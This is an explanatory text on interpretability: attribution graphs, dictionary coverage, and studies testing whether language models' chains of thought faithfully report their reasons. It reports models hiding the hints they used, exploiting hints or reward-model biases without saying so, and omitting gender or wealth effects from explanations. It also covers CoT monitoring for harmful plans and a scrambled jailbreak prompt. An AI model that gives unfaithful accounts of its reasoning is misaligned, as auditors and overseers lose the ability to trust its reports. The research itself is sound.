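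Researchers can test a feature's label by altering the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" should make the last digit wrong but leave the rough size of the answer alone. When these features were suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The labels seem roughly right, at least for this sum, but the features may do something else on inputs nobody has tried.

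Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that even a complete, correctly labeled list of features might not show that a model is safe. A model that represents the world will probably represent deception too, if only because people write about it, so a deception feature is not evidence of a fault. They suggest a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a task).

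To support that claim, an auditor would need every connection between features as well as every feature. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these connections from the dictionary's weights and found that many of the strongest joined features with no obvious relation. Two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together on ordinary text, where the connection then has no effect. To filter out such connections, the researchers weighted each one by how often and how strongly its two features were active together. This weighting is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it could hide connections that matter when an unusual input activates both features. It also tends to hide cases where one feature prevents another from becoming active, since the two are rarely active together.

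These objections matter much less when researchers use the list to look for problems than when they treat it as a guarantee. If they find a circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour and an intervention confirms it, the finding holds even if the list is incomplete, just as a single pair of applications can prove that a lender's model uses postcode.

### Small networks that people have read in full

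Adler, Alistarh and Shavit claimed complete interpretations of several small trained networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (April 2025). Most of the networks they studied had one hidden layer and computed formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)" from yes-or-no inputs.

A neuron can compute "x₃ and x₆" as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The networks that Adler and colleagues studied spread each such calculation over a set of neurons, and the sets could overlap. Suppose neurons 4 and 10 both compute "x₃ and x₆", while neurons 10 and 12 both compute "x₂ and x₄". If only x₂ and x₃ equal 1, neuron 10 becomes active even though neither pair is complete, because it adds up inputs from both pairs. Neurons 4 and 12 stay at 0, so neither set is fully active. As long as the sets don't overlap much, the next layer can distinguish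 a true match from a single neuron that is active for the wrong reason.

Adler and colleagues recovered these sets by looking at which of the network's weights are positive, negative or zero, without running the network on any inputs or training a dictionary. The result is closer than a dictionary to an account of what the network uses, because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. They extracted the full computation for formulas that contain no "not" and for a one-dimensional imitation of a vision task.

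These networks show that training can produce superposition that people can decode. But the researchers knew what kind of formula to look for, and the networks had only 20 yes-or-no inputs, so anyone could check all roughly one million combinations. When the formulas became too complex, the sets no longer fitted into the network and its accuracy broke down. For networks with more layers, Adler and colleagues offer a framework and some preliminary results. They regard the circuits that others extract with sparse autoencoders and transcoders as approximations of the original model.

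### How an attribution graph is built

For large language models, researchers more often settle for estimating what influenced the output. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that links the words, the active internal features and the output, and shows the estimated strength of their effects.

Researchers first train a dictionary of features to imitate the model's neuron layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substitute the dictionary for the neurons to create a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

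A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain much, so researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study. At each layer, they add back the difference between the layer's real output and the dictionary's version. They also hold the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

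With those parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. This resembles the sum rule for attribution scores. It always holds, even if the dictionary captured almost nothing, because any part of the computation the dictionary missed goes into the graph as an error node. An error node affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so nobody can trace where its contents came from.

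Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a different gap, which doesn't appear as an error. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for its correct answer, B, connected the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. It didn't show how the model had picked 1945, because the model made that choice through attention.

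The graph also shows only active features by default, but the fact that a feature is inactive can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, much as comparing the loan applicant with someone who had a fraud flag showed that the applicant's clean record mattered.

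### How much survives pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues cut it down. They ignore the signs of the effects and rescale those arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

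Suppose the output receives 6 from one feature, −3 from another and 1 from an error node, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first feature gets 80% of its input from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another error node, while the second gets all its input from "Dallas". The word's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.78, and the other 0.22 comes from the error nodes. Because the calculation ignores signs, opposing effects don't cancel the way they did in the Shapley value for postcode.

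With the usual settings, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. They measure what is lost with a completeness score, which is based on how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from errors. The nodes they cut count as errors. These are the scores for one prompt about an acronym.

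| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The top 27 nodes account for more than half of the score, while the last 99 nodes in the largest graph add only 0.04. Cutting those 99 makes the graph much easier to read, but it could easily remove a feature with a small effect here and a large one elsewhere.

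A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that can be traced back to the words without passing through an error. In one example the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If a fifth of the input at each step came from errors, only 64% of the influence would be traceable after two steps and 51% after three.

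People then simplify the graph further by grouping similar features by hand and leaving out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a maths problem". Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this difficult to quantify. Their published examples are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model, as they did with Texas and California. Researchers also use such graphs to check a model's stated reasoning against its internal steps.

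The tests partly support the graphs. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. To change the model's output, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of just switching them off. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

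### Missing from the dictionary or cut for size

A gap in a graph can mean that the dictionary had no feature for something, or that it had one and the researchers didn't trace it. Mazur and colleagues separate these cases in their graphs for image generators. They start from one internal feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, and work backwards, repeatedly tracing the inputs of the most influential features found so far. They stop after tracing 1,000 features or when none are left. Reconstruction-error nodes hold what the dictionary failed to capture, and separate truncation-error nodes hold the effects of features that were found but not traced.

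A better dictionary could shrink the reconstruction errors, while a longer search could shrink the truncation errors. A longer search would take a lot of computing time, at about 40 minutes per graph on one high-end graphics processor.

For target features in the part of the network that handles the image, the internal features left in a pruned graph account for 46% of the input-dependent signal the graph is meant to explain. Error nodes of both kinds account for 30% and the network's inputs for 12%. The remaining 12% or so is lost to pruning and a rule that drops very small effects. For target features in the part that handles the text, internal features account for 84%. Each graph explains a single internal feature at one place and one step, so these figures don't measure how much of a picture the method can explain.

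A graph with large gaps can still help to find influential features, though in one test its advantage over a much simpler method was modest. The network tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies a white one. Over eight prompts of this kind, the unaltered network produced the requested colour in 36.2% of pictures. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and suppressing three more features from the graph raised it to 82.1%. Choosing the three extra features because they tended to be active together with the one for red gave 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, that method ruined the object in 21.7% of pictures, compared with 13.8% for the graph.

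As of 2026, coverage figures range from under half to over four-fifths, depending on the network, the part of it studied and the definition of coverage. Mazur and colleagues measured shares of one feature's input, while the completeness scores for language models weight many nodes by their influence, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether coverage is improving. None of these methods has come close to explaining everything, even on typical inputs.

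### High average coverage and rare inputs

Better average coverage would not settle the safety question. Suppose a method leaves a share ε of the computation unexplained, averaged over all inputs, and some class of inputs makes up a fraction q of the total. The average unexplained share within that class can be as high as ε/q, capped at 100%. A method that explains 99% on average may therefore explain nothing about a class that makes up 1% of inputs. Average coverage would have to exceed 99.9999% to guarantee any coverage of a class that occurs once in a million inputs.

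The average is even less informative about inputs missing from the sample. Suppose we imitate the loan model with 50I + 20 max(S, G) + 10P − 20PI and test the imitation on applicants without a fraud flag. Its error is zero, but it is wrong by 60 points on the first applicant with a flag. Ameisen and colleagues note that their dictionaries could likewise have no error on the training data and still compute a different function from the original model. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and making the dictionary match every layer instead of just the final output, but they say they can't guarantee that the dictionary works in the same way as the model.

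They also give a real example of poor coverage on an unusual prompt. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malicious software, scrambling the letters of the request to get past its safeguards, and the model refuses. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what led to the refusal. People who want to misuse a model deliberately look for unusual prompts like this one, so the prompts with the worst coverage may well matter most for safety.

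The error nodes in this graph at least show that it is incomplete, whereas a SHAP score of 0 for the fraud flag gives no sign that anything is missing. Developers could measure the share of errors for each prompt and treat a high share as a reason for caution. A low share would be a weaker reason for confidence, because the graph for the multiple-choice question could have had no error nodes and still not have shown how the model chose 1945.

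## When language models state their own reasons

Tracing internal features takes specialist tools and access to a model's weights, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both the explanation and the chain of thought read like accounts of what went into the answer, and researchers often treat them that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or a dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

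A language model generates its stated reasons one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what produced the answer. The reasons are too short to list every word that could have changed the output, so it makes most sense to judge them as an account of what influenced it most. Readers may still treat them as an account of everything the model used. Someone who wants to know whether a model considered an applicant's gender, and finds no mention of gender in its reasons, will probably conclude that it didn't.

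Stated reasons can leave out a factor that mattered, name one that didn't, or rank factors in the wrong order. Suppose a language model replaces the lender's formula and weighs the six inputs exactly as the formula does. It approves the original applicant and then gives one of these explanations.

- "You have a good income and no fraud warning." This leaves out a factor, because an applicant in a listed postcode also needs savings or a guarantor.
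- "You filled in the newer form." This names a factor that had no effect.
- "Your savings mattered more than your income." This gets the order wrong if we compare the applicant with someone who has neither, but it is right if we compare them with another high earner who has no savings.

Most experiments test whether a model's explanation omits a factor that influenced its output. This is the easiest fault to test for because researchers add the factor themselves, so they know what the explanation should mention.

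### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of experiment to Turpin and others, who added biasing features to prompts in 2023. These included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and an authority figure's endorsement of one answer. The features shifted the models' answers but never appeared in the models' explanations.

In most later studies, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. The hint serves the same purpose as a watermark planted in an image. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

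Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young also reports that when further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

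Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from two standard tests. Five of the hints were pieces of text, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. Young then used two methods to measure how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
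|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
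| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and referred the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentions the professor in passing and then argues for the same option on other grounds would count under the phrase search but perhaps not under Claude's assessment. The choice of method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of the 12 models by phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but ranked seventh by Claude's assessment, at 68.3%. Young compared the two methods but did not check either against human labels.

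These rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could have contributed. The differences between models in the same experiment are probably more reliable. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% according to Claude, and had almost no relation to model size. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that models trained to reason at length mention hints significantly more often than other models do.

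Someone who read only the final answers would also miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and exactly zero. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option and didn't ask for their reasons.

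Hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too.

### Incomplete or false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network computes too many things at once to describe in a few sentences. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

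To test this, Zaman and Srivastava ran the usual hint experiment on three small models. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then asked whether these chains of thought had helped to produce the answers.

One check replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one of the models with the black squares. Another check made the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For the same model, at least half of the texts that could be checked this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

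They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes without a hint, and let x_h and c_h be the question and the reasoning with one. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint anywhere. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 50%, the direct effect is 40 points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it led to gives 30%, the indirect effect is 20 points. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect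 for the black squares.

So the reasoning often did affect the answer. But a stated reason can help cause an answer and still mislead an auditor. Suppose an applicant's postcode leads a model to write at length about their lack of savings, and that passage then leads it to refuse the loan. Replacing the text with dots would change the decision, so the text would pass that check, but an auditor who read it would not learn that the postcode had played a part.

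Zaman and Srivastava's remaining argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question. If n of them switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k such responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for one model, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. With the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava think this contrast counts against the idea that models mention hints at random, because random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint.

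If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses have an 89% chance of including at least one mention. If each has a 0.1% chance, 16 responses have only a 1.6% chance. A steep curve and a flat one could therefore come from the same random process at different rates. A loan applicant gets only one explanation, so the rate for a single response is the relevant one.

The language model that judged whether each text mentioned the hint also performed poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two checks on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

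They claim only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the rest of a chain of thought false, not that every chain of thought is faithful. This claim is sound. People also leave out most of the causes when they explain something, and a listener can ask for more. But an auditor who wants to know whether postcode influenced the output reaches the same wrong conclusion from an incomplete explanation as from a false one. The difference matters more to developers, because asking for more detail might repair an incomplete explanation but wouldn't improve a false one.

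### Editing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) also test whether a model names factors that didn't matter, which hints can't show. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender. It cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills in one explanation and the older woman's experience in another.

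Their measure compares two numbers for each concept in a question. To find a concept's real effect, a second language model rewrites the question so that the concept is missing or has a different value, and the researchers collect 50 responses to each version. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the edit, the effect is

Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)]

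averaged over the edits. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing. The other number is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts, so it is highest when explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

A question describes two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one on a low income. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

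| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | Mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How rich they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

GPT-4o's explanations had all three faults. They never mentioned wealth, which had by far the largest effect, and always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost none, so the order was wrong too. The plain correlation between GPT-4o's two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses the other questions in the set.

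All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the two GPT models gave its ambiguity as the reason. When the information about wealth was removed, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training that makes models avoid judgements about social groups. Refusing to choose may well be the better behaviour, but ambiguity wasn't the GPT models' whole reason for it.

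An auditor who looks only at a single score can miss the fault they care about most. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth, which had a considerable effect on its answers. When the researchers swapped the men's incomes, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the one who asked for help. None of the three concepts had much effect on Claude's answers, so there was almost nothing to rank. We can conclude very little from its score of 0.45, which has a 90% interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

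Matton and colleagues found similar faults in models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. One question describes a 19-year-old cheerleader who collapsed at practice, denies being underweight and refuses further treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

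These models date from 2024 or earlier, and each set had only 30 questions. The measure also has the weakness of any test that changes one thing at a time. If an explanation of the original loan decision mentioned savings, the measure would count that legitimate reason against the explanation, because the guarantor backs up the savings. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

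### Informative without being complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a different aim, which is to catch models that plan something harmful. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that models struggle to carry out complex plans without writing down some of the steps, so their chain of thought (CoT) may reveal a plan even if it isn't a full account of their reasoning.

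METR gave three models maths problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as one that gave it as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR estimated how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything down.

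In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to decode without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then it adds 7. The text passes because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues.

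The hints in earlier studies were simple enough to use without written reasoning, which may be why models so often left them out. A postcode or a gender is just as simple. A model can refuse people from certain postcodes without working anything out in writing, so an auditor who reads its reasoning may find no mention of the postcode.

METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect a clue from the reasoning alone, without seeing the prompt. It detected the clue in 99.3% of the runs that used one, and did almost as well when the clue was simple. But these were hard maths problems, where a correct answer without a proper derivation looks suspicious, whereas a loan refusal that mentions only the lack of savings would look normal.

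The detector raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If one run in a thousand involved something harmful, an equally accurate detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real one. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and says this could have led the models to mention the clues more often. Results for newer models differ so much between models and tests that developers can't assume any given model's reasoning text is reliable.

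### Checking the reasons against the computation

Researchers can use attribution graphs to check a model's stated reasons against its internal steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did in 2025. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) traced a graph for each reasoning step of a small Llama model and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether the step was correct. The classifier scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school maths problems, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best alternative on each scored 0.76 and 0.63. Predicting correctness doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, because the model may not have relied on a correct step.

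Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to test that directly on a model of the same size. Tracing every token of a long text would take too much memory, so for each sentence they pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They trace a graph from those tokens and condense it into a row of numbers, then compute a second row to represent the sentence as written. From these they build two networks of sentences, one based on the traced graphs and one on the written text, and treat a large mismatch between the networks as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

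The method correctly classified 69.0% of the texts on a set of logic questions and 78.0% on a set of factual ones, compared with 52.9% and 61.1% for a language model that judged only the written reasoning. The correct labels are uncertain, because people assigned them without seeing the computation, using criteria such as whether a text seemed to rationalise an answer already chosen. The method also represents the written sentences with numbers taken from the model's own activations as it processed them, so it compares two views of the model's interior rather than comparing the computation with what a reader would understand. It produces a single score, from which an auditor couldn't learn what the text left out.

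Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which parts of a model's activity it is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same word and all later ones. Averaged over positions and 1,000 varied prompts, this gives a matrix for each layer,

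J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and word t, and t′ is the same word or a later one. Multiplying the current activations by this matrix, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce. The average matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to mention, and not only what it happens to write in this case.

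When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For another model, which they had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, the lists included "reward" and "bias".

Anthropic's researchers find that only a small part of Claude's activity takes this form. Claude uses it for tasks that need several steps of internal reasoning. When they suppressed this part, they report, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

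If that is right, a factor can be missing from a stated explanation for two reasons. It may have affected the answer through processing that the model can't put into words, in which case asking for a fuller explanation wouldn't help. Or the model may have been able to state it but left it out, in which case the lens might reveal it. For example, an auditor could use the lens to look for words about race or wealth while a model reads a postcode.

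Finding such words would be a good reason to investigate further, for example by changing the postcode. Not finding them would mean much less, because Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A postcode could also affect a decision through the much larger part of the model's activity that the lens doesn't cover.
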